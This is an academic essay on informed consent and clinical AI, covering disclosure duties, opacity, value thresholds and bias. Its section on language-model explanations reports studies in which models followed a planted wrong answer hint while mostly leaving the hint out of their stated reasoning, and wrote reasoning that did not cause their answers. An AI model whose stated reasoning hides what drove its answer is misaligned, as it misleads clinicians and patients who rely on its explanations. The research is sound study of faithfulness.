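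Inexperience with the software is a closer match. Cohen cites a 2005 Connecticut case where an appeals court held that a reasonable patient would want to know that her dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready for business. He also cites a 2012 Utah decision that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment, though that decision has had little influence. A physician is in a similar position to the dentist during her first week with a prostate system that her hospital has never tested on its own patients. She is no longer in that position after two years of checked results, even if the program is the same.

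### Nonhuman judgement as a material fact

All these cases concern what people did or failed to say. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a law-review Note on radiology, Lee Rodriguez argues that they support a further claim, that patients are entitled to know about a machine's judgement itself. This is the strongest recent argument against parity because it does not require showing that the machine is inaccurate or that anyone has a financial motive.

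Rodriguez begins with informed consent law's assumption that diagnoses come from a human mind that could, in principle, explain its reasoning. This is becoming less true in radiology, where programs sort the queue of scans, flag suspected abnormalities, and supply first impressions that guide where radiologists look. These programs can contribute to a diagnosis without the patient knowing. Courts already treat the identity and role of the decision-maker as relevant to autonomy when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez concludes that nonhuman judgement is material under the *Canterbury* test, because patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care. The proposed rule would require disclosure once a program contributes meaningfully to the judgement, but would not give patients a veto or a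 technical explanation.

The Note opens with a patient waiting for MRI results. A trusted doctor comes in smiling, says there is no tumour, and signs the report. Weeks later the patient discovers that an algorithm had ruled out cancer, and that if it had been wrong, nobody could have explained why.

Anyone would find this disturbing, but the example combines several possible causes. The doctor seems to have contributed no judgement of her own, the program's result could not be explained, and the decision-maker was not human. To isolate the last cause, suppose instead that an unnamed radiologist in another city ruled out the cancer, the doctor signed without looking at the scan, and the radiologist has since died and left no notes. The patient has much the same complaint. Now suppose that a program found nothing suspicious, and the doctor then studied the scan herself and agreed. It is hard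 to say what the patient has lost, even though a program still read the scan first.

Rodriguez's precedents have the same limitation. They can show that patients have an interest in who made a judgment and in what role, but because surgeons, trainees and outside readers are all people, they cannot show that it also matters whether the judgment came from something nonhuman.

The Note also warns that undisclosed machine judgement may leave consent without "its animating premise of human agency at the point of judgment". But consent protects the patient's agency. That was the court's concern in *Canterbury*, and the court did not ask what kind of mind had produced Spence's advice. If consent also protects the clinician's human judgement, then machine judgement threatens it by definition. On this point Rodriguez assumes the threat that the argument needed to establish.

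The difficulty is clearer with older technology. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) points out that clinicians do not usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or rule-based risk classifiers with patients, even though these tools affect treatment and also produce judgements without a human mind. Rodriguez could fairly reply that current practice is weak evidence of what clinicians should disclose. The other possible reply is that such devices are only background tools. That may also be right, but it would mean that the tool's role is decisive and that its being nonhuman matters little.

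A better argument starts from the Note's remark that the patient trusted the doctor to reason on the patient's behalf. Patients decide whom to trust. If a doctor lets a patient believe that she assessed his scan when she merely signed a machine's output, she misleads him about that decision and may deprive him of a reason to ask for a second reading. This threatens his autonomy, and the argument needs no special premise about machines. But it covers only cases in which the doctor did not do the reasoning, so it does not support a general duty to disclose machine judgement that she has properly checked.

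### A trainee who takes part in care

Temsah and colleagues make a more modest comparison. They think objecting to a language model is more like objecting to a trainee's participation or a change in the clinical team than like refusing a particular test or treatment. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who or what meaningfully takes part in their care, especially when that participation affects responsibility, trust or how well someone performs a procedure.

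The comparison suits a supervised system well. A trainee can contribute a great deal while a senior clinician remains responsible, and telling the patient about her doesn't imply that she is dangerous or that the patient may dictate how the team works. Such disclosure can be brief. A consent form from Hawaii Pacific Health, a hospital group, explains in one sentence that doctors in residency programmes may perform portions of the surgery under supervision. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 76* gives hospital patients the more specific right to know the name and licensure status of any student nurse or staff member who examines, observes or treats them.

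Examining, observing and treating all bring the trainee into contact with the patient. A resident who suggests a diagnosis at a team meeting without seeing the patient is a closer match for decision support, and the wording of the New Jersey law would not obviously cover her. Temsah and colleagues likewise consider patients' claims strong when they concern interventions on their bodies or the disclosure of their health information, but "less clearly established" when they concern the tools a clinician reasons with. Patients who accept a resident are also helping to train her, and they may reasonably want a say in that. This reason for disclosure does not apply to a locked system, which does not learn from the patients it is used on.

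### The role the output plays

Each comparison so far fits some uses of machine learning but not others, and the type of software does not explain the difference. Hatherley's restriction to decision support is therefore a sensible start but not enough, because that label does not determine what an output does in a given consultation. In Hurley's case, what mattered was which tissue Bowen cut and how qualified he was to cut it, not whether he was called an extension of the surgeon's hands.

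For the man with prostate cancer, the right comparison depends on how the output affected his physician's recommendation. If she had already decided on surgery, for reasons she could explain, and the system agreed, its output was one more input, like a journal article. If she was undecided and gave its recommendation some weight, while checking it against the rest of his record, the system was more like the resident at the meeting. If she would have recommended whatever appeared on the screen, she let the system decide for her, and the right comparison is House's unread signature. If the hospital chose the system to reduce the number of operations, *Moore* is relevant in all three cases, however carefully she reasoned.

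The physician may not know which version she is in. If she saw the word "operate" before she opened his file, she may have looked for reasons to agree and may still sincerely believe that she reached the conclusion alone. A note of her opinion written before she saw the output would be better evidence than her memory.

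## Whether a machine's reasoning is harder to explain than a clinician's

A physician who keeps her own judgement separate from a system's output may still not know how the system produced that output. Opacity is the degree to which people cannot work out how a system or a mind reached its conclusion. If machines are opaque in a way that clinicians are not, and patients understand less as a result, the parity argument's third premise is false.

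### Secrecy, complexity and unfamiliar concepts

People call systems opaque for different reasons. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II, whom Cohen quotes, describes systems that developers could explain but choose not to, perhaps to protect a trade secret. Other systems follow rules too complex for anyone to grasp. Price's example is a rule that patients have a higher risk of stroke if their measurements fall in a particular region of a space with many dimensions. Sometimes nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly which factors produced the result.

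Even people who discover the factors behind a machine's prediction may not understand why they matter. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), imagine a network that predicts disease from a combination of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holiday trips to Italy. A doctor could read that list to a patient and neither would understand why those factors predicted disease.

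Older medical software was easier to follow. To build an expert system, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as facts and if-then rules, so anyone who knew the rules could retrace how it reached an answer. In a deep network, training sets millions of numerical weights that no person chose. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) points out that engineers could still describe every calculation, but the description would be too unwieldy for a person to understand.

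All of this can be true of a clinician too. She may keep her reasons secret, as John Moore's physician did. Her judgement is also too complex to trace through her neurons, and nobody can rerun her brain with one symptom changed, as an engineer can rerun a program. She may be unable to put some of what she knows into words, as when she senses that a baby is unwell before she can point to a sign. Bjerring and Busch mention the view that medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody could meaningfully encode in a machine.

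A clinician can usually offer reasons as well, whereas a bare risk score comes with none. She may not know what made her suspect an infection, but she can still mention the baby's temperature and poor feeding, which the parents understand and another doctor can check.

### The unanswered why-question

Bjerring and Busch argue that opaque systems conflict with shared decision-making. In steps, their argument is:

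1. A patient can make an informed decision only if the clinician can explain why she recommends one diagnosis or treatment over another.
2. A clinician ought to follow a system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than she is, unless something overrides that obligation.
3. Nobody can explain why an opaque system gives one output rather than another.
4. Therefore, a clinician who follows an opaque system cannot explain her recommendation.
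5. Therefore, her patient cannot make an informed decision, and shared decision-making fails.

In one thought experiment, a network predicts an aggressive breast cancer better than any human expert. It uses hundreds of variables and has found correlations that the medical community cannot explain. The network puts the risk for a patient called Mary at 92 per cent. When she asks why, her doctor can cite the network's record of accuracy but can't say what about her accounts for the figure. In a second version, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts well above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment, and her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't explain why her preferred one scored so low.

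The second version is more persuasive. If hormone treatment scored low because Mary's tumour lacks the receptors it acts on, she has little reason to try it, but if it scored low because very few patients like her have received it, she might reasonably take the chance. She can't tell from the ranking alone which is true, and she needs to know in order to apply her own values. The explanation matters less in the first version, because the right response to an accurate figure of 92 per cent is much the same whatever its cause, unless Mary could change that cause.

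The argument relies heavily on step 2. Bjerring and Busch describe these systems as decision aids and accept that a doctor and patient may look for alternatives when a recommendation conflicts with the patient's values. If Mary's doctor examines the tumour and can say why surgery suits it, he has an explanation that does not depend on the network. The argument therefore applies only to a clinician who has nothing to add to the network's output. Bjerring and Busch also admit that they chose extreme cases and that many medical systems will be less opaque.

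Blackman and Veerapen reviewed thirty-four publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They object that many arguments for explainability confuse using an unexplainable system with relying on it alone or letting it make the decision.

Hatherley doubts that using an opaque system would leave clinicians unable to answer basic questions such as "Why have you diagnosed me with condition x rather than y?" He adds that if it did, disclosure would not help, because a clinician who admitted using the system would still have to say "the AI told me so".

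He is right that disclosure does not explain the ranking. But it would tell Mary that an explanation is missing, which she might not realise if her doctor answered with confident generalities. She could then ask for a second opinion, or give the ranking less weight against her own preference.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London replies to arguments like Bjerring and Busch's by denying that medicine normally meets their standard. Doctors often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment works. In a passage that Bjerring and Busch quote, London writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". "Associationist" here means based on observed correlations rather than known causes. Other writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review give examples, including the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants,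 and gastric bypass surgery for obesity. London also argues that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk.

One worry is that this would justify relying on anything. Cohen tests it by imagining a physician who decides whether to operate by consulting astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Any reasonable patient would want to know. An opaque system might seem similar, because the physician cannot explain how it works either.

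Cohen answers that the toy has a further defect, which is that the physician has no epistemic warrant, or good reason, to believe it is reliable. He compares a well-tested medical system to aspirin, which physicians recommend without telling patients that they themselves have no idea how it works. (Pharmacologists identified aspirin's main mechanism in the 1970s, but by then doctors had been prescribing it for about seventy years.) The physician need not have checked the evidence herself. She probably knows little about the trials behind most drugs she prescribes, and relies on their approval by the Food and Drug Administration.

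This suggests a rule that physicians must disclose their reliance on a system only when there is no such sign of reliability. Cohen finds the rule interesting but isn't sure that reasonable patients would draw the line there. He also asks why testing shouldn't be required directly, if the real aim is to make developers test their systems. The rule also seems too weak for untested systems, because a physician using one that is no better than chance should stop using it, not just disclose it.

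Bjerring and Busch accept that some treatments work for unknown reasons, but they see two differences between ordinary medicine and an opaque network. When a doctor does not understand a blood test, somebody else usually does, whereas nobody understands the network's inner workings. And even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can describe its trials to the patient, including who took part, how the researchers ran them and how large the effect was.

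The second difference is doubtful. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can appraise an opaque system much as she would a trial, for example by comparing her patient with the people in the training data. Developers would have to publish information about that data, but they could do so without making the system explainable. A more serious difficulty is that results may not carry over from one hospital to another. A writer quoted in the review describes software that outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training, but could not grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

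The comparison with aspirin also has a gap. A doctor who recommends aspirin can say she chose it because her patient has a headache and aspirin relieves headaches, even if she cannot explain what happens after he swallows it. With Mary's network, the choice itself is unexplained. Another of the quoted writers makes a similar point about lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. Doctors do not fully understand how lithium works, but they know which facts about the patient led them to prescribe it.

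The example of aspirin shows that patients can make informed decisions without knowing how a treatment works, but not that they can do so without knowing why the doctor chose it for them. Machine-learning advice is more like a reliable test that nobody understands. A good record justifies believing the test's result, but whether the patient then knows enough to choose a treatment depends on what else the doctor can tell her.

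### Reliability as a ground for reliance

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop the appeal to reliability into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if she cannot follow the calculation.

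Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers should have checked the system's answers against known solutions and experimental data. They should know whether its results reflect real features of the problem or only the way they built the model. The system, or the methods behind it, should have a record of successful use. Finally, experts should have assessed it. Reliability can also vary between institutions, and Durán and Jongsma report that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

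Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools can do this job instead. Such a tool is usually a second program that represents the inner workings of the first, for example by colouring the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. But a doctor who relies on the coloured scan has to trust that the second program represents the first correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good reason to test explanation tools, though it doesn't show that they are useless. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about how much transparency matters. They present their theory as not requiring it, yet at one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

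They argue that being justified in believing an output is not enough to justify acting on it. They describe a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and still disagree about what to do.

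This leads Durán and Jongsma to deny that opacity threatens patient autonomy. A patient loses autonomy if a system suggests only one treatment and she has no chance to refuse it, and that would be just as bad if everyone understood the system. They recommend that systems rank several suitable treatments and that doctors explain what the options would mean for the patient, without having to explain the algorithm. This is good advice, but giving patients more options does not solve the problem in every case. Mary already had a ranked list, a description of the side effects and the right to refuse, but she lacked a reason for the ranking.

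The article drew several critical commentaries. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of its arguments compelling but still saw reasons to fear such algorithms. They also questioned how the article separates justified belief from justified action. This separation can be hard to maintain. To call a sepsis detector reliable, a developer has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case it catches, and that decision is partly a judgement about what doctors should do.

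Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answered that their list of signs was never complete. They were willing to add others, such as one critic's proposed measure of how uncertain each output is. They agreed that doctors need not become programmers, but said that doctors must at least understand the quality of the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

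That last requirement brings back some of the explanation that reliability was supposed to replace. A doctor who can judge that a chemotherapy dose is reasonable must have reasons, such as the patient's weight and kidney function, and she can give them to the patient. But a doctor cannot check in this way a network like Mary's, which is far beyond human experts. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can go part of the way towards the explainability that autonomy needs. Validation can show a patient how far to trust a prediction, but not how the prediction relates to her own case.

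### Whether people face an easier test

If clinicians are opaque too, demanding more transparency from machines may be a double standard. Zerilli and co-authors (2019) make this argument and, according to Durán and Jongsma, reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, at least in some situations. Hatherley notes this debate but limits his own argument to a parallel one about bias.

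The case for treating machines and clinicians equally starts from the fact that people can be wrong about why they reached a decision. A surgeon who trained in a department that operated on nearly everyone may sincerely tell a patient that she recommends surgery because of the size of his tumour. If she would have found another reason to operate had the tumour been smaller, her explanation is a rationalisation, and neither she nor the patient can tell.

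Peters (2023) replies that giving reasons also changes how people behave, since someone who has explained a decision tends to act in line with the explanation afterwards. The explanation then becomes a better guide to her conduct than it was when she gave it. If the surgeon says that she operates because of the tumour's size, she is under some pressure to treat the next patient by the same rule, and her colleagues can point out when she doesn't. A program that produces an explanation alongside its output is under no such pressure.

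A clinician can also respond to new reasons. If the patient tells the surgeon how much he fears incontinence, she might change her recommendation. And she can answer for her advice, whether by apologising, defending herself before a regulator or losing a lawsuit.

Of these abilities, responding to reasons matters more to autonomy because it lets the patient test the advice against what he cares about before he decides. This helps him even if the surgeon is mistaken about where her opinion came from. Being accountable for the advice afterwards may make clinicians more careful, but being able to sue later does not help a patient understand his options. Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians can in any case be accountable for using a system they do not fully understand, as they already are for MRI scanners.

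When a machine-learning system supports a clinician's decision, the patient can still question the clinician. The patient loses this benefit only if the clinician cannot say anything about the recommendation beyond the output itself.

### Explanations written by language models

Large language models complicate the contrast because they also give reasons. A clinician can ask one why it suggested a diagnosis, mention a symptom she had left out, and get a fluent reply. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, but a model's explanation, like the surgeon's, can be convincing without being faithful.

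In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models gave an answer and up to five reasons, each with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked again. The answers changed only about 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of the stated reasons were not individually necessary.

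This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one clue is removed. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a reason corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the rate of correction is based on only the few questions each model had got wrong (eight for ChatGPT), and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

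Their other main test is more worrying. When the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases but followed it about as often as the others. The models rarely chose B wrongly after a subtler influence, a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always B.

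Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) holds that it does, but cites a paper that argues otherwise. A model might omit the hint as a doctor omits a step that seems too obvious to mention. But the omission could still mislead a clinician. If a referral letter names the wrong disease and the model repeats it, she needs to know that the diagnosis came from the letter. An explanation that cited only the patient's symptoms would make the letter and the model look like two independent opinions.

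Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with fourteen models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated answers. In part of it, they changed a clinically meaningful detail in each question, such as "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still reasoned about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. In 72.9 per cent of cases across the eleven models whose reasoning they could examine this way, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

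Keeping the same answer was usually not an error. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. But the written reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, which a careful doctor would have noted before dismissing it. A model may have taken account of the detail without writing this down, but two further tests do not depend on what the reasoning mentions. Cutting short or altering the written steps left accuracy almost unchanged in most of the fourteen models. Asking for reasoning also gave no overall advantage over asking for the answer directly in the nine models where the researchers compared them.

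Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not cause the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did cause the answer. Their tests do not establish that the reasoning does this. Decorative reasoning might still help a reader check an answer. Most of the models were small, and every question was multiple choice. Developers have released newer models since both studies, so the percentages may not describe the tools clinicians use now.

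*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical language models often gave less faithful explanations for correct answers than for incorrect ones, possibly because a model that has in effect learned the answer doesn't need the steps it writes down. The paper compares this to a medical student who memorises that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams but could miss the patient whose confusion has another cause. Experienced doctors also recognise common illnesses at once and supply the reasons later, so this is not peculiar to machines.

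Patients do not always need an explanation that is faithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model's explanation for recommending surgery is that a tumour is large and fast-growing, the physician can check whether it is and whether that justifies an operation. If so, she can give those reasons to the patient as her own, even if something else produced the model's answer. A patient can benefit from a surgeon's rationalisation in the same way, provided the reasons are good.

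The danger is greatest when the physician cannot check the machine's explanation. When she reads a fluent paragraph about a disease outside her specialty, she may think she has an explanation and repeat it to answer the patient's question, whereas with only a score she could easily see that she had none to give.

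## Values and biases built into recommendations, textbooks and clinicians

A physician can understand exactly how a system works and still pass on a judgement that her patient would reject. When developers decide in advance, for all patients, which outcomes matter and how much, they build values into the recommendation, and a patient who follows it may be acting on priorities that are not his own.

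### How values enter an output

Developers make a value judgement when they choose what a system should predict. A program for prostate cancer that predicts only survival gives a man no information about the incontinence he may fear. The choice can also be unjust. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, cite a widely used algorithm that helped select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much patients would cost, but American health care had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting the resulting racial bias would have raised the percentage of black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5.

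Values can also enter through the order in which a system lists treatments. The best-known example is Watson for Oncology, which IBM no longer sells and which McDougall (2019) describes in *Computer knows best?*. Trained by oncologists at a New York cancer centre, the program read a patient's record and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer returning. McDougall treats this as ranking by length of life, although a treatment can delay a cancer's return without prolonging life. Neither measure accounts for how well the patient lives.

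Large language models also acquire values when people rate their answers during training. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School thinks this feedback raises a deeper ethical question than biased datasets, which have received most of the scrutiny. The feedback trains a model to favour a particular perspective, such as a physician's, a hospital administrator's or an insurer's.

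### The dispute over Watson

McDougall objected that Watson applied the same value to every patient, although one person with terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy and another may want only relief from symptoms. McDougall also argued that Watson's colour-coded list made the choice look as if it had a correct answer, so doctor and patient might not notice that it involved values. If the value judgements in such systems are "fixed and covert", McDougall warned, medicine could slide back into paternalism, with the computer taking the role the doctor once had.

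A doctor could still go through the ranked list with the patient and ask what he cares about. McDougall did not think this was enough, because respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to determine the ranking, and asking for his reaction afterwards gives him a smaller role.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that Watson only gives advice, and that the doctor and patient still decide. He added that machine learning might be better able than an overworked oncologist to take a patient's preferences into account. He also suggested that doctors already rank the options they present, which should have worried ethicists long before machines did the ranking.

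This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Watson introduced the problem. McDougall did not quite claim that, and admitted that human doctors often fail to share decisions. Di Nucci is less convincing about whether the ranking was neutral. He worries that including the patient's point of view might make Watson's advice "not purely medical", but it already wasn't, because ranking treatments by disease-free survival puts that outcome ahead of the others.

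### A threshold the patient does not share

The clearest case of an embedded value is the threshold at which a system recommends treatment. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his co-authors (2022), whom Hatherley cites, object to software that applies one threshold to everyone. In breast screening, their example, a low threshold leads to more biopsies of healthy women and a high one to more missed cancers, and women differ in which mistake they would rather risk.

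The arithmetic is simple enough to work through for the man with prostate cancer. Suppose a system estimates that his cancer has a probability p of spreading if nobody treats it. Let H be the harm of operating on a man whose cancer would never have spread, and B the benefit of operating on a man whose cancer would have. The operation is worthwhile on average if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

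p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the developers judged that a needed operation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. Then H is 1, B is 9, and the threshold is 10 per cent. The system estimates this man's risk at 15 per cent, so it recommends surgery.

The man agrees about the benefit, but he dreads incontinence and weighs the harm of a needless operation three times as heavily. For him H is 3, so his threshold is 3/12, or 25 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, his expected benefit is 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, and his expected harm is 0.85 × 3, or 2.55. By his own values he should not have the operation, so the recommendation is wrong for him even if the prediction is accurate.

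A surgeon gives the same bad advice whether she took the rule of operating above 10 per cent from a textbook or picked up the habit of operating at about that level during her residency.

The formula simplifies how people choose by assuming that the man weighs each outcome by its probability. Two men who agree about H and B might still choose differently because one of them cannot bear even a small chance of the worst result. The prediction may also be less precise than it looks. If the data support only a range from 10 to 30 per cent, the man's threshold of 25 per cent falls inside it, and the calculation does not settle what he should do.

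### Whether anyone can see the values or change them

The example supports Hatherley's reply that values are built into textbooks and clinicians too. He claims that the values in software pose a negligible threat to autonomy, but only if the clinician knows what those values are and reaches the decision responsibly with the patient.

Clinicians may often fail to meet the first half of this condition. A textbook can at least print a 10 per cent threshold, whereas software can display only the word "operate", leaving the physician unable to tell whether the predicted risk was 15 per cent or 85. Her patient's dread of incontinence should reverse the advice at 15 per cent but not at 85, so she could discuss his values with him for an hour and still not know whether to recommend surgery.

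A clinician's values can be just as hard to see. Few surgeons could state the probability at which they operate, whereas a developer can look up the program's threshold. But a surgeon can adjust her threshold without knowing what it is, as when she becomes more reluctant to operate after the man tells her how much he fears incontinence. She can also do this with software if it shows her the probability. Hatherley's condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be, because a surgeon who can use the prediction without the developers' weighing of harm against benefit does not have to know what that weighing was.

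Birch and his co-authors recommend that software either show the probability or fit its recommendation to the patient's values. A questionnaire could collect those values, as financial advisers ask investors how much risk they will accept. Birch's team admits this would be difficult. The wording of a question can sway the answer, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed them. Some patients have no preference, so developers would still need to choose a default for them.

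These difficulties also affect ordinary conversations about values. When the same researchers surveyed American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents disliked the idea that either a human reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them.

With a language model, a physician can type in what her patient cares about. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much difference this makes. Four models each made recommendations for a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, then rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. With no stated preferences, the average was 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. A patient whose preferences were not entered could therefore get more or less aggressive advice depending on which model the physician used.

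Basu then added patient preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models acknowledged the preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu calls this 3 to 7 per cent of the largest possible shift, but on a scale with a maximum shift of four points, it is 13 to 27 per cent. A small shift is not necessarily a fault, because some treatments are right whatever the patient prefers.

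The direction of the shift matters more. When a patient's preference clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's rating moved the right way every time, but Gemini 3 Pro's only 62.5 per cent of the time. This was a small pilot that put each question to each model once, and developers have since replaced these models. A physician who reads that a model's recommendation accounts for her patient's wishes should still check whether those wishes changed it.

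Basu designed the pilot partly to supply data for "Values In the Model" labels, which a symposium on AI in health care had proposed as an equivalent of food nutrition labels. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* argues for them on the grounds that a recommendation can appear objective while steering the decision towards an institution's priorities. One label per model would probably not be enough, since GPT-5.2's default rating was 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case. Knowing that a model leans towards aggressive treatment would alert a physician to be careful, but she would still need the probabilities to work out what suits her patient.

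### One threshold in every clinic

A surgeon who operates when the risk reaches 10 per cent affects only her own patients, but a program with the same threshold affects patients at every hospital that buys it. If the man with prostate cancer consults a second surgeon, he might find one who would wait until the risk reached 30 per cent. But if both surgeons rely on the same program, he will probably hear the same advice twice and take the agreement as confirmation.

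Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion when a machine contributes to their diagnosis, because a locked system gives the same output whenever it receives the same data and so cannot usefully check itself. A doctor who reconsiders a case may notice her mistake, though Ploug and Holm concede that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They think the second opinion could come from an independent system instead of a person.

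Language models give remarkably uniform advice on contested cases, even though they usually generate text partly at random and so can answer the same question differently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, assembled 50 cases in which two options were both medically reasonable but served different values. One case was a choice between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will and discharging him. The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times and to 25 physicians once.

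The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70 per cent of their votes. The models' recommendations were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. A patient who asked one model repeatedly would therefore see little sign that doctors disagreed.

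This does not show that models are more rigid than individual doctors, because each physician answered only once and might be just as consistent if asked ten times. But one model applies the same priorities to every patient it reaches, whereas 25 physicians bring 25 sets of priorities. Chandak and colleagues estimated these priorities from the choices and found that they differed considerably between models, though most models fell within the physicians' range. The differences between models support Ploug and Holm's suggestion of a second system, provided it is not the same model under another brand. The estimates are rough because they depend on judgements about which values each option serves, and physicians who made those judgements independently agreed only 59 per cent of the time.

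Variation among clinicians does not protect autonomy by itself. Surgeons' thresholds differ because of where they trained and what they have seen, rather than what their patients want, so a man who finds a cautious surgeon has been lucky. Variation helps mainly because disagreement between two doctors shows the patient that he has a choice. His physician could also show him this by telling him that the risk is 15 per cent and that reasonable people set different thresholds.

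A national guideline can spread a threshold as widely as software can, although clinicians can and do depart from guidelines. If a patient sees one physician and never seeks another opinion, a program's threshold threatens her autonomy no more than the same threshold applied by the physician. Uniformity poses an extra threat to patients who seek a different view and cannot find one.

### Biased systems and biased clinicians

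Embedded values can make a recommendation wrong for a patient even when the prediction is accurate, whereas bias makes the prediction itself less accurate for some groups. Hatherley notes that many medical systems perform significantly better on white patients than on patients from other ethnic backgrounds, often because the training data did not represent everyone.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2021) argues that physicians should disclose the risks of opaque systems when those risks are serious and likely enough. He thinks three risks can qualify: attackers might alter a scan so that the system misreads it, the system might be biased, or its assumptions might not match a patient's circumstances. In one example of the third risk, a program rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was accurate for past cases because hospitals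 had treated asthmatics more intensively, but it would be dangerous to send an asthmatic patient home because of it.

Hatherley replies that attackers have more to gain from insurance fraud than from harming patients, and that simple detectors catch most altered images. He thinks hospitals should give unreliable systems a very narrow role, or none, until testing shows they are safe. The asthma case supports him, because telling an asthmatic patient that the program may not suit her would not help her choose, whereas a doctor who knows why her asthma matters would keep her in hospital.

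Hatherley thinks his opponents are inconsistent to demand disclosure about software when nobody expects clinicians to disclose their implicit biases. These are attitudes that clinicians may not know they hold, and they harm patients on the basis of race, gender and social status.

Kiener anticipated this objection and gave two answers. The first is that patients know people can be prejudiced but tend to assume that machines are not, so saying nothing about the machine leaves them with a false belief. Where patients do assume this, the argument is good. But Kiener supports it with research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. That research is mainly about people who use the machines, so it is limited evidence of what their patients believe. The argument would also weaken as the public learned more about biased software.

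Kiener's other answer is that a physician is to blame for harm from her own prejudice, while harm from a biased system is a risk of the procedure that the patient accepts by consenting. But this shifts blame onto patients, which Hatherley warns against, and signing a form about algorithmic bias doesn't get a black patient a better prediction.

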